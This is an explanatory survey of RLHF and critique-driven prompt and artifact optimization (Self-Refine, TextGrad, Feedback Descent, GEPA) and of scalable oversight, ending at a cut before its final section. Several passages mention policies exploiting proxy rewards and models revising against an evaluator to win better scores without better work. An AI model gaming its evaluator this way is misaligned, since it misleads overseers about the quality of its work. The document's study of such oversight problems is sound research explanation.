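# Written Feedback as Weak Supervision: Critique-Driven Optimization, RLHF and Scalable Oversight

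## Two ways to turn a judgement into better behaviour

Large language models first learn to write by predicting text, but this alone does not make them behave the way people want an assistant to. Developers then use human judgement to improve their behaviour. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), compresses people's judgements into a numerical reward and adjusts the model's weights (its internal parameters) so that its answers earn more of that reward. Critique-driven optimization, a newer family of methods, leaves the weights unchanged. A person or a program writes down what is wrong with an output, a model revises it, and the cycle repeats. Researchers compare the two as forms of supervision because models increasingly do work that the people checking it could not do themselves.

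### One summary, two kinds of feedback

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), InstructGPT, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions, summarized a Reddit post. The poster's boyfriend had invited her to spend Mother's Day with his parents, and she asked whether it was too soon. The summary mentioned the invitation and her unease but left out that the couple had only just started dating and had not discussed a future together. It also omitted that she could not see her own mother that day, which was partly why he had invited her. A reviewer pointed out these omissions in two sentences.

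The reviewer's criticism is real, but suppose the reviewer had also scored the summary 4 out of 5. On an example scale in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a 4 means correct, clear and useful. That is a fair grade for the summary, but it doesn't convey the reviewer's criticism about the mother.

The two sentences of criticism go directly to a model, along with the post, the first summary and an instruction to write something better. In the experiment, the model wrote many revisions, and the one picked by the researchers' selection step addressed both complaints. A revision drawn at random from the same batch garbled one complaint, missed the other and added that she should go, which the reviewer had not asked for. When the model received the instruction but no criticism, it returned the first summary with a new capital letter and an extra comma.

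A *critique* is text that describes what is wrong with an output or how to improve it. The *critic* is the person, model or program that writes the critique, and the *editor* is the model that reads it and revises the output. The output being revised is a *text artifact*, which here is a summary but could also be a program, a molecule written as text, or a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). An *acceptance test*, usually a score or a comparison between two versions, determines whether to keep the revision. Repeating these steps produces a better text without changing the model's weights.

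### How a score becomes a weight update

A rating such as 4 takes more steps to change a model's behaviour than a written critique does. Lambert divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the final step.

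Developers rarely train directly on a score like the 4 given to the Mother's Day summary. They usually train on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, and they can convert ratings into comparisons by pairing a high-rated answer with a lower-rated one. The Mother's Day summary would become the winner in a pair with a summary that scored, say, 2. Lambert notes that even when reviewers say how strongly they prefer one answer, developers often reduce this to a winner and a loser before training.

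The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the *scalar reward* r, for any prompt and answer. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If answer a has a reward of 2 and answer b a reward of 1, the predicted chance that a reviewer prefers a is about 73%. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. Training minimizes −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)), averaged over all pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the winner is one point ahead and 1.31 if it is one point behind. In the second case, the training step moves the two rewards towards the order the reviewer chose.

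*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that this step restricts RLHF to preferences that are transitive and that a scalar reward can express. If reviewers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, perhaps because they weigh accuracy in one comparison and tone in another, no three scores can reproduce their choices.

In the last step the developer trains the *policy* π, the model whose behaviour is at stake, to maximize

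E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer sampled from the policy, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this step. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities over possible answers have moved from those of the frozen copy, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Developers accept the penalty because the reward model is only a *proxy reward*, an easily computed but imperfect substitute for the judgement they care about. Without the penalty, the policy can move towards answers that the proxy scores too highly.

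The policy answers a batch of prompts (each complete attempt is a *rollout*), and the reward model scores the answers. The training algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly to make the word pieces in high-scoring answers more probable and those in low-scoring answers less probable, and repeats the process with fresh answers. By the end of training, the reviewer's opinion of one summary accounts for only a tiny part of a change spread across billions of weights.

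Many developers now use a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the lab DeepSeek. The policy attempts the same prompt several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's spread. It makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. Because the group's average serves as the baseline, developers don't need a second large network to predict rewards.

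### Scarce supervisors and less able ones

*Weak supervision* is a loose term for feedback that falls short of what one would want for training. The supervisor may be a good judge with little time, such as a senior physician who can review ten answers a week. Or the supervisor may have plenty of time but know less about the task than the model does, such as a layperson reviewing the same answers.

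Feedback is scarce largely because it takes time and money to collect. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) paid annotators to criticize and repair faulty Python programs for *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*. The exercises suited beginners, yet each annotated program took 27 minutes on average and cost $23. Comparisons are quicker to make, but RLHF needs many more of them, and Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, delivered over several weeks, as a smaller one. RLHF is already a remedy for scarcity, because a trained reward model can score any number of answers that no reviewer will see. The two sentences about Mother's Day, however, concern only one summary unless somebody finds a way to apply their lesson to others.

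Extra hours help much less when the supervisor can't judge the task reliably. If a layperson consistently prefers the confident wrong answer, ten thousand comparisons will train the reward model to prefer it too. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish two research programmes that address this problem. Weak-to-strong generalization looks for training methods that let a strong model learn the right behaviour from a weaker model's flawed labels. Scalable oversight tries to improve the supervision itself, such as by giving the human judge an assistant or having two models debate. Jin, Li and colleagues propose asking less of the supervisor, who only has to act as a *weak critic*. A weak critic is less able at the task than the model and suggests a direction for revision without having to know the answer.

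*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to provide reliable supervision that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. This supervision can take the form of labels, reward signals or critiques. Other researchers use the term more loosely to include work that people could check, but not often enough. The looser definition includes a physician who could check a model's medical answers but lacks the time, while the strict one includes only a layperson who lacks the expertise. A method that works for the physician may not help the layperson.

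*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) explains why methods for scalable oversight in the strict sense are hard to test. The tasks that need such oversight are by definition ones that humans struggle to evaluate, so it is hard to verify that a method worked. It is also unclear what an overseer should do when a system trained this way appears to misbehave, since the overseer may be wrong.

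*Sandwiching*, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, gets around this by choosing tasks where somebody knows the answer. The model's ability falls between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable performance out of the model, using any technique except help from experts or expert writing. The experts only grade the result at the end. In Cotra's example, non-clinicians try to make a language model give only sound medical advice without consulting clinicians or the medical literature.

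Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions from specialist exams, or 100 about short stories of some 5,000 words under a five-minute limit, and could chat with an unreliable AI assistant. Existing answer keys replaced the experts. People with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own unassisted scores by up to 36. Each task had only five participants, and the researchers dropped one from each group who did better alone than the model did. The exclusion fits the design, which requires non-experts, but it leaves only four people behind each figure. Participants did not change the model's weights, so any gains came through text.

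Researchers often express results of this kind as the *performance gap recovered*, which is the share of the gap between a baseline and the best achievable result that a method closes. Suppose a model answers 60% of medical questions correctly under unaided lay supervision and 90% under expert supervision. If a new method with the same lay supervisors reaches 75%, it has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, or half the gap. With an expert ceiling of 80%, the same 15-point gain would count as 0.75, so the fraction means little without both endpoints. Computing it also requires a trustworthy ceiling, which is unavailable for tasks that nobody can grade.

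### From training on critiques to revising with them

The Mother's Day example comes from the first study of *Imitation learning from Language Feedback* (ILF), a hybrid of the two approaches. A person criticizes a model's output, an editor writes several revisions, and a selection step keeps the one that seems to incorporate the criticism best. The developer then trains a model to produce such revisions directly, so the critique guides the revised text and training on that text changes the model's weights. Scheurer and colleagues reported in 2022 that a human judge preferred the summaries of a model trained with only 100 critiques to those of the original Reddit posters 51% of the time, give or take 5 points. The researchers wrote the critiques themselves, and the judge was one of them.

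The larger follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), had less encouraging results. For each of 5,000 posts, hired annotators compared two summaries and wrote a critique of a third. They also wrote their own summaries, which were a much tougher benchmark than those by the Reddit posters. The ILF model's summaries beat the annotators' 31% of the time, slightly more often than those of a model trained on the human summaries (29%). The researchers got a higher win rate by using the comparisons to train a reward model, which then picked the best of 64 candidate summaries. When the reward model picked from the ILF model's candidates instead, the win rate rose to 51%. On this task, then, combining comparisons and critiques worked better than using either alone, although the 51% figure comes from a separate round of judging.

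Chen and colleagues applied ILF to code. Using 122 human critiques, they raised the share of beginner Python problems that a small model solved on a single attempt from 26% to 36%. Training on programs that the annotators had repaired by hand reached 33%, and critiques and repairs from InstructGPT reached 25% at best. The researchers called their method "a weak version of scalable oversight" because an overseer improves the model merely by evaluating its outputs, without demonstrating the task. "Weak" is accurate because human feedback was scarce and expensive, but the annotators were no less able than the model. They could fix the programs themselves, and the researchers used automatic tests to choose which revisions entered the training set. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) later combined the code and summary studies and kept the phrase.

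Two other methods from 2023 do without the training step. In Self-Refine (Madaan et al.), a single model writes an answer, criticizes it and revises it. In Reflexion (Shinn et al.), a model that fails at a task writes a note on what went wrong and reads it before the next attempt. Later systems, including GEPA and Feedback Descent, use the same loop to improve reusable artifacts such as system prompts rather than single answers.

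People disagree about how far such a loop can go. Advocates hold that a model learns more from a sentence of criticism than from a reward, and some add that the critic can be less capable than the model. Sceptics reply that the model will keep a lesson after the text is removed only if the lesson has changed its weights. Much of the disagreement is about facts that experiments can test. An editor that receives a critique also gets another attempt, and usually an acceptance test, so the improvement may owe little to what the critique said. A model revising against an evaluator may find ways to get better evaluations without improving the work. An overseer can read a rewritten prompt line by line and still fail to predict the behaviour it will produce. And where nobody can score the result, someone has to check the critic, including the AI critics that some labs have trained to help human judges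 find mistakes.

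## How models improve from criticism without weight updates

In the Mother's Day example, two sentences of criticism repaired one summary but no others. Methods for improving text through criticism differ mainly in what happens after such a repair. Some check that the revision is better than the original, some save the criticism for later attempts, and some revise a prompt instead of a single answer, so the change affects every answer the model gives.

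All of these methods combine up to five parts. The Mother's Day experiment had an artifact, a critic, an editor and an acceptance test. The fifth part is a *memory* of past feedback, which a single revision doesn't need. A method can also do without a critic. *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) describes OPRO as showing a model earlier prompts with their scores and asking for a better one, so the editor has to infer why the low-scoring prompts failed.

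### Critique and revise

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, define the loop with three prompts to a single model:

1. The model answers the request.
2. The same model reads the request and its answer, and writes feedback.
3. Unless a stop condition applies, the model reads the request, every earlier answer and all the feedback so far, and writes a new answer. The loop then returns to step 2.

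In one of their examples, the first answer is a Python function that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The feedback describes this as slow and recommends the formula n(n+1)/2, and the revised function computes the sum in one line. To get such feedback, the researchers put sample critiques in the prompt, each naming a phrase to change and an action to take.

Self-Refine has a memory, since the editor receives the whole history, but its basic version has no acceptance test, so it returns the last revision even if an earlier one was better. Editing stops after a fixed number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or when the model's own feedback indicates that the work is done. That signal is unreliable when the critic can't detect mistakes. On mathematics problems, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and accuracy hardly changed.

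The opposite mistake is to keep editing an answer that was already right. *Learning from Mistakes via Cooperative Study Assistant for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that Self-Refine's performance fell after two rounds because it kept editing correct answers. Without access to the correct answer, the critic could hardly tell good responses from bad ones. A smaller model, asked why its answer was wrong, just copied part of the question. Madaan and colleagues partly address the problem in a task where the model invents acronyms and a revision can improve one quality while spoiling another. They also have the model score each quality, and they use the scores to help choose the output.

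Reflexion bases the critique on a signal from outside the model, such as an error message from running a program, and keeps that signal separate from the model's written reflection on it. The survey *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (2024) considers this an improvement on Self-Refine but notes that someone has to design a suitable signal for each task.

### Passing criticism backwards

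Revising a prompt is harder than revising an answer, because the reviewer finds the fault in the answer but the editor has to change the prompt that led to it. Similarly, in neural network training, the error appears at the output, but the parameters that need adjusting lie many steps earlier. Training solves this with the chain rule, which multiplies the effects of the steps in between. For example, a small increase in a parameter might raise the prediction by three times as much, and an increase in the prediction might raise the error by twice as much. Increasing the parameter then raises the error by six times as much, so training lowers the parameter.

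Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, imitate this procedure in words, building on an earlier method called ProTeGi that coined the term "textual gradient". A model answers a question using a prompt, and an evaluator comments on the answer. The evaluator can be another model, a set of program tests or a simulator. TextGrad then makes three requests to a language model:

| Request | Counterpart in numerical training |
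|---|---|
| Given the answer and its evaluation, criticize the answer | How the error depends on the output |
| Given the prompt, the answer and that criticism, explain how to improve the prompt | How the error depends on the parameter, by the chain rule |
| Given the prompt and the criticism of it, write a new prompt | Move the parameter in the direction that lowers the error |

For the Mother's Day summary, the first request might produce "mention that the couple only just started dating". The second might turn this into "the prompt should ask for the background a reader needs to give advice", and the third would write that into the prompt. The wording of the requests stays the same across tasks. In a system with more steps, TextGrad works backward, repeating the second request for each link. If one text feeds several later steps, TextGrad collects the criticism from all of them. When it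 tries a prompt on several questions, it joins the criticisms end to end, whereas numerical training would add up numbers.

The analogy between written feedback and gradients is loose. Numerical training has a step size that controls how far each update goes, and Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* that TextGrad has no equivalent. They also doubt that the analogy explains why such methods work.

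TextGrad has an acceptance test for some kinds of artifact but not others. For difficult science questions, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had GPT-4o revise its answer three times and then took a majority vote over all the versions, without testing whether any revision beat the one before. In the prompt experiments, GPT-4o criticized and rewrote a prompt for the cheaper GPT-3.5, using three training questions in each of 12 rounds. After each round, they tried the new prompt on a separate validation set and adopted it only if it did better than the previous one. Melcer and colleagues call these two policies "naive" and "validated" selection. GPT-4o is also more capable than GPT-3.5, so the prompt results can't show what a weak critic would achieve.

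TextGrad's memory is short by default. The editor works from the latest version, although an optional setting shows it earlier ones.

### Keeping every critique

Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, build both a memory and an acceptance test into the loop. Their evaluator compares a new candidate x with the best artifact so far, x*, and returns two things:

E(x, x*) → (p, r)

The preference p is 1 if the candidate is better and 0 if it isn't. The text r explains why the winner is better and how to improve. Each round then runs as follows:

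1. The editor reads x* and all the feedback so far, and writes a candidate x.
2. The evaluator returns p and r.
3. The method adds x and r to the memory, whatever the value of p.
4. If p = 1, x becomes the new x*. If p = 0, x* stays.

The loop ends after a set number of rounds, or after several in a row without a winner. Because step 3 ignores p, the editor can still use the feedback on a failed attempt. In one experiment, the artifact was code that draws a unicorn. If a candidate loses because the unicorn's legs aren't attached to its body, the loop keeps the old drawing, but the editor gets the feedback "make sure the legs are connected to the body" before trying again.

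GPT-5-mini judged the drawings against a written rubric. One version of the rubric called for realistic anatomy, with a neck about one and a half times as long as the head and a horn two to three inches above the eyes. Because models can favour whichever picture they see first, the researchers asked for each judgement twice, with the order swapped. They counted a win only when both verdicts agreed, and discarded the comparison after three inconsistent attempts. These precautions applied only to the verdict (p), and nobody checked whether the stated rationale (r) gave the real reason for it.

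In the experiments on molecules, most of the critic was software. The researchers scored each molecule with

score = −Vina − 10 × (1 − QED)

where Vina is a simulated measure of how strongly the molecule binds to a target protein (more negative means stronger) and QED rates its resemblance to a drug from 0 to 1. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, a blog post about the method, compares two molecules. The first has a Vina of −6.8 and a QED of 0.824, so it scores 6.8 − 1.76 = 5.04. The second, the heart drug metoprolol, has −7.1 and 0.714 and scores 7.1 − 2.86 = 4.24. From the scores alone, an editor would learn only that the first is better. The written feedback adds that the first molecule binds less strongly because it lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that would attach to the protein. A chemist would conclude that the next candidate should keep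 the first molecule's core and add the amine. In these runs the editor saw the ten best molecules so far instead of a single winner.

Lee and colleagues derived critiques of prompts from scores. They ran two prompts on the same training examples and sorted the examples by which prompt succeeded. A model then proposed hypotheses about each group (perhaps that one prompt fails when a question has two constraints), and the researchers passed on only those that a statistical test supported. The editor therefore received a text summary of hundreds of right and wrong answers.

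### A population of prompts

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) maintains a pool of competing prompts. It starts with a simple prompt, a set of examples, a way of scoring answers and a fixed budget of rollouts. It splits the examples into a feedback set, which it learns from, and a validation set, which it uses only for scoring.

The *feedback function* returns a score together with text. Often the text already exists, such as a compiler error message that scoring would otherwise reduce to a zero. For questions that require several documents, the function lists the documents the system still had to find. For a task about following instructions, it lists which constraints the answer met and which it missed. For a privacy task, it only splits the score into answer quality and leaked personal information. People can also write explanations for individual training examples.

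One round of GEPA has five steps:

1. Choose a parent prompt from the pool.
2. Run it on a minibatch of three examples from the feedback set, and record the scores, the feedback and the model's intermediate reasoning.
3. Give all of this to a reflection model, which works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt. Agrawal and colleagues call this *reflective mutation*.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same three examples. If its average score isn't higher than the parent's, discard it.
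5. If the average is higher, add the revised prompt to the pool and score it on the whole validation set.

GEPA's reflection model both writes the critique and revises the prompt. Its standing instructions are to extract specialized facts about the task and any strategy that generalizes. Each revision starts from a parent prompt that contains earlier lessons, so GEPA doesn't keep a separate file of old critiques. If a system uses several prompts, GEPA edits them in rotation, and an optional step combines two descendants of the same ancestor that improved different prompts. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best validation average.

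The choice of parent in step 1 is based on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options that no other option dominates. One prompt *dominates* another if it scores at least as well on every validation example and better on at least one. GEPA keeps the prompts that have the highest score on at least one example, then drops any that are dominated. It draws a parent at random from the rest, giving each prompt a chance proportional to the number of examples on which it leads. Agrawal and colleagues found that when the search always edited the prompt with the best average score, it soon got stuck refining one idea.

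### Two rounds with invented scores

Suppose the task is to summarize posts like the one about Mother's Day. For each post, a reviewer has written a checklist with four essential facts and a 50-word limit. A summary's score is the share of these five points it satisfies. The starting prompt, P0, is "Summarize this post." Its summaries of four validation posts average 0.6.

P0 is the only prompt in the pool, so it becomes the first parent. It scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 on three training posts, an average of 0.6. The feedback on the first, the Mother's Day post, lists the two missing facts: the couple had only just started dating, and the poster couldn't see her own mother. The reflection model writes P1, which adds "Include how long the people have known each other and any circumstance that explains their behaviour." P1 scores 1.0, 0.6 and 0.8 on the same posts, raising the average to 0.8, so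 it enters the pool and gets a full validation.

| Prompt | Post A | Post B | Post C | Post D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| P1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

P1 is better on average but worse on post A, where the extra background pushes the summary over 50 words. P0 leads on A, P1 leads on B and C, and they tie on D. Counting the tie for both, P0 has two examples and P1 has three, so GEPA picks P0 as the next parent with probability 2/5 and P1 with probability 3/5.

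Suppose GEPA draws P1. On three new training posts, P1 scores 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, an average of 0.8, and receives the correct feedback that two of the summaries are too long. The reflection model then writes P2, which adds "Use at most 25 words." All three summaries now fit the limit, but each leaves out two essential facts and scores 0.6, so GEPA discards P2 without trying it on the validation posts. If the budget ended here, GEPA would return P1.

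The two rounds took 20 rollouts, including four to validate P0 at the start. With the 300 validation examples that Agrawal and colleagues used for several tasks, a rejected prompt takes six rollouts and an accepted one takes 306, and they used most of their rollouts for validation. In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) therefore let any prompt that passes the minibatch test become a parent at once. They build a pool of 100 prompts and fully validate only 20. They also note that GEPA wastes rollouts when the parent answers every question in the minibatch correctly, because it finds nothing to fix. By default, GEPA shuffles examples without regard to the parent's weaknesses. *AdaGEPA* (2026) replaces at most one example in the minibatch with one that targets a weakness.

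Testing a revision on three examples is noisy because a model's answers vary from run to run. If a useless revision passes by luck, the full validation will probably expose it, but GEPA has no later step to recover a useful revision that fails by luck.

### Text proposes, scores select

The feedback in the second round was accurate, but GEPA discarded the revision it prompted. A vague or mistaken critique can also lead to a revision that happens to score higher, and GEPA keeps that revision. Feedback Descent treats the artifact the same way, although it keeps the critique for later. In both methods, the text suggests what to improve, but a score or a preference determines which revisions are kept, so the supervision isn't purely verbal. Self-Refine's basic loop and TextGrad's revision of single answers are closer to purely verbal supervision.

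The evidence that an acceptance test helps is less consistent than Self-Refine's problems would suggest. Melcer and colleagues compared naive and validated selection on three benchmarks and found no significant gain from validation in their main experiment. But they had only five validated runs per set-up, so they could easily have missed a gain.

This division of labour matters for both kinds of weak supervision. Agrawal and colleagues gave GEPA between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per task on Qwen3 8B, a small open model. A physician who can review ten answers a week would need three and a half years to score the smallest of those runs. She could write explanations for a few dozen training examples instead, but something else would have to supply the scores. For a supervisor who knows less than the model, the difficulty lies in p. A layperson might write a useful remark about an answer but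 still prefer a confident wrong version to a correct one, and Feedback Descent would keep the wrong version. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on strong evaluators, which may be scarce in some fields.

### Lessons in text and lessons in weights

The prompt that passes the test is text that a person can read. In GEPA's privacy task, the starting prompt was a short request to rewrite a user's query without revealing private information. After a few accepted revisions, it was a long manual with rules about names, dates and internal jargon. One intermediate version recommends replacing a particular course code with "an interdisciplinary health minor", a detail that seems to come from a training example. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) calls such a prompt "fast weights" because it can incorporate a lesson while the model stays unchanged. Stanford AI Lab argues that text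 suits continual learning because knowledge in a model's actual weights is so entangled that a new update can damage old abilities.

Lessons specific to one task can hurt performance on others. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) used GEPA to improve an agent's prompt on one batch of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, then on a second. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, mostly through named lessons about individual tasks, and the lessons from the first batch hurt performance on later work. Prompts have transferred better between models on the same task. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B also helped the larger GPT-4.1 mini.

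| | RLHF | Critique-driven optimization |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator supplies | Comparisons or ratings, which train a reward model to score further answers | Text about what went wrong, plus a score or preference if the method has an acceptance test |
| Where the lesson is stored | In the weights, mixed with everything else the model has learned | In the revised artifact and, in some methods, a memory of past critiques |
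| What it can change | How likely the model is to give any answer to any prompt | For a prompt, what the unchanged model does when it reads the text; for an answer, program or molecule, only that item |
| How to undo it | Restore an earlier copy of the weights, which also removes later lessons, or train again | Delete the passage or restore an earlier version |
| Whether it carries over to other tasks | It can affect every task, for better or worse | Only where somebody supplies the text, and task-specific lessons may hurt |

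## The view that written feedback teaches more than a reward

Reinforcement learning often takes thousands of attempts to teach a model a task. Feedback Descent and GEPA attribute much of this to the reward. An evaluator that scores an answer has often identified what is wrong with it, but the training algorithm receives only the score. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a judge who wants far more cherries in a cake but writes down only "4/5", so the baker has to bake many more cakes to find out what the judge wanted.

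The loss of information grows with the length of the task. A research agent may work for 5 to 30 minutes and leave a log of its searches, reasoning and errors, but reinforcement learning reduces all of it to one number. A reward after every step would help locate the mistake, but it wouldn't show what the mistake was or how to fix it. Stanford AI Lab adds that evaluators have already done the reasoning, so writing it down takes little extra effort.

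Agrawal and colleagues argue that a language model can use what it has learned from reading a great deal of text to make sense of a compiler's error message, whereas a weight update computed from a reward of zero makes no use of that knowledge. They also prefer text because many developers can't train the weights of the best models but can edit the prompt.

### What a critique adds

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Lee and colleagues point out that a preference between two outputs carries at most one bit. It carries less when the outcome is predictable. If a reviewer has a 73% chance of preferring the first answer, learning the choice provides about 0.84 bits. A rating on a five-point scale provides at most log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits.

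If a model fails a problem twelve times out of twelve, the reward gives GRPO nothing to reinforce, because GRPO scores each attempt against the group's average. A critic could still point out where each attempt failed. *Learning, Fast and Slow* describes an experiment in which a model had to find a path between two points in a network and almost never succeeded at first. With reinforcement learning alone, the reward stayed near zero for about 250 training steps. When GEPA also revised the prompt, using text that identified where each path broke down, measurable reward appeared around step 50. With the early prompts, the model solved only a few problems, but those successes gave reinforcement learning something to reinforce.

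A two-sentence critique contains far more than one bit of text, but its value depends less on its length than on how much it adds to what the editor already knows. Suppose a summary should contain eight facts, and the editor knows that exactly one is missing but has no idea which. A critic who names the fact provides three bits (2³ = 8), whether in five words or fifty. If the editor can already see which fact is missing, the same critique provides none. A critique that confidently names the wrong fact does harm, and can be just as long.

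The most useful critiques may therefore concern things the model had no way to work out. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt specified the answer key's conventions, such as exact values instead of decimals, which the model could not have learned by doing better mathematics. With these conventions in the prompt, answers that had nearly matched the key now matched it.

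A critique can also help when the editor already has the relevant information but hasn't applied it. Lee and colleagues compared Feedback Descent's drawings with the best ones the same model produced after reading the judge's full rubric. After five rounds of feedback, Feedback Descent's drawings won every comparison in 13 of 20 combinations of subject and style, and at least half in the others. The rubric already set out the standard, so the feedback must have helped by applying it to a particular drawing. However, the same model wrote the feedback and picked the winners, so the drawings may have improved mainly by that model's standards.

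### The convergence argument

Lee and colleagues also give a mathematical argument in an appendix. They treat the artifact as a point z in a space with d dimensions, one for each independent way it can vary, and write r(z) for its quality. A critique provides a direction v in which to move. The argument needs three assumptions:

- Quality changes smoothly. A constant L limits how quickly the slope can change.
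- The slope stays steep until the artifact is nearly as good as possible: ½‖∇r(z)‖² ≥ μ(r(z\*) − r(z)). Here ∇r is the gradient, which points uphill, z\* is the best artifact and μ is a positive constant. This means that the search can't get stuck on a mediocre peak.
- Critiques point uphill on average. The expected direction is α∇r(z), with α above zero, and the variance around it is at most σ²‖∇r(z)‖².

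With a suitable step size, each round then multiplies the expected gap between the current quality and the best possible quality by at most

1 − μα² / (L(α² + σ²))

With L/μ = 10, α = 1 and perfect critiques (σ = 0), the gap shrinks by 10% a round, and 44 rounds reduce it to 1% of its original size. If the errors are as large as the gradient (σ = 1), the gap shrinks by 5% a round and takes 90 rounds to reach 1%. The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions, so with the same constants the bound is the same whether an artifact can vary in 5 ways or 5,000. Lee and colleagues call this *dimension-free* convergence.

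They contrast it with two ways of searching by score alone: trying every point on a grid, and sampling points at random and keeping the best. Even for a simple dome-shaped quality function, the expected gap after N random samples shrinks only in proportion to N^(−2/d). Halving that gap takes 2^(d/2) times as many samples, which is twice as many in 2 dimensions, about a thousand times as many in 20, and about 10¹⁵ times as many in 100.

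The contrast overstates the disadvantage of reinforcement learning, which uses scores to estimate which way to move rather than searching blindly. In this idealized setting, a method with exact scores could adjust one dimension at a time and measure how the score changes. About d + 1 measurements would give it the whole gradient, so the number of measurements needed would grow in proportion to d rather than exponentially.

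Real critiques also seldom cover every dimension at once. "Make sure the legs are connected to the body" addresses one fault in a drawing that may have dozens. Lee and colleagues analyze a similar case, in which each critique reveals one randomly chosen component of the gradient. The variance σ² rises to d − 1, and the number of rounds grows in proportion to d, so critiques that mention one fault at a time scale no better with dimension than the patient score-only search above. The calculation doesn't account for a good critic picking the worst fault instead of a random one, which should help.

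Stanford AI Lab cites a separate proof, by Du et al., that reinforcement learning can need exponentially more samples than imitation, a richer form of supervision in which the learner sees correct behaviour. A critique usually gives the learner less information than that.

Lee and colleagues describe their results as "motivation rather than rigorous guarantees" for text. Prompts and molecules don't form a smooth space, and critiques sometimes contradict one another.

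### A theory without gradients

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, do not use the smooth space. In their model, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and reads feedback on it. Each action also earns a reward, which the agent never sees. The agent considers *hypotheses*, each a description of the problem complete enough to determine both the rewards and the feedback. A *hypothesis verifier* checks whether the feedback contradicts a hypothesis, much as a software test can show that a program is faulty but not that it is correct.

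The theory assumes that the agent has such a verifier and can work out what reward any action would earn under a given hypothesis. It also assumes that, on average, the true hypothesis fits the feedback at least as well as any other, which rules out a consistently misleading critic.

Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by its *transfer eluder dimension*. Roughly, this is the longest sequence of actions in which, at every step, two hypotheses can both fit the feedback so far and still disagree about the reward for the next action. A lower number means that each piece of feedback settles more. They calculate it for a hidden solution of L steps, each with S options. A combination lock with four digits works the same way, with L = 4 and S = 10:

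| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows in proportion to | For the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 10,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 40 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | L | 4 |
| The whole correct solution | A constant | 1 |

Learning which digit is wrong eliminates most of the attempts, and learning the correct digit eliminates most of the rest. But the gap between the first two rows depends on the reward being all-or-nothing. If the lock displayed the number of correct digits, a solver could vary one digit at a time and open it in about 40 attempts. A more informative numerical reward can therefore provide much of the benefit of a critique.

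Xu and colleagues also prove that, by this measure, learning from feedback is no harder than learning from reward if the feedback is *discriminative*. Feedback is discriminative if, whenever two hypotheses imply different rewards for an action, the feedback on that action helps to tell them apart. A critic who praises the tone of a wrong answer and overlooks the error doesn't meet this condition, and if the feedback is random text, the difficulty is infinite.

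Their performance guarantee applies to an algorithm called HELiX. It keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the feedback, takes an action that is best under all of them if there is one, and otherwise tries the action with the highest reward under any of them. Over T rounds, its total shortfall from the best possible reward grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round falls towards zero. Xu and colleagues conjecture that the common practice of showing a model its past feedback and asking for another attempt has no such guarantee. In their experiments on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, this practice generally did worse than HELiX. Feedback Descent's editor works in much the same way, so the proof doesn't cover it.

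Another danger is misreading the feedback. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) describes a method that infers hidden constraints from feedback and tests each one before relying on it. On a film recommendation task, the method succeeded 73% of the time with at most 20 evaluated outputs and 86% with at most 60. The best prompting method in the comparison succeeded 42% and 48% of the time, respectively.

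### GEPA against reinforcement learning

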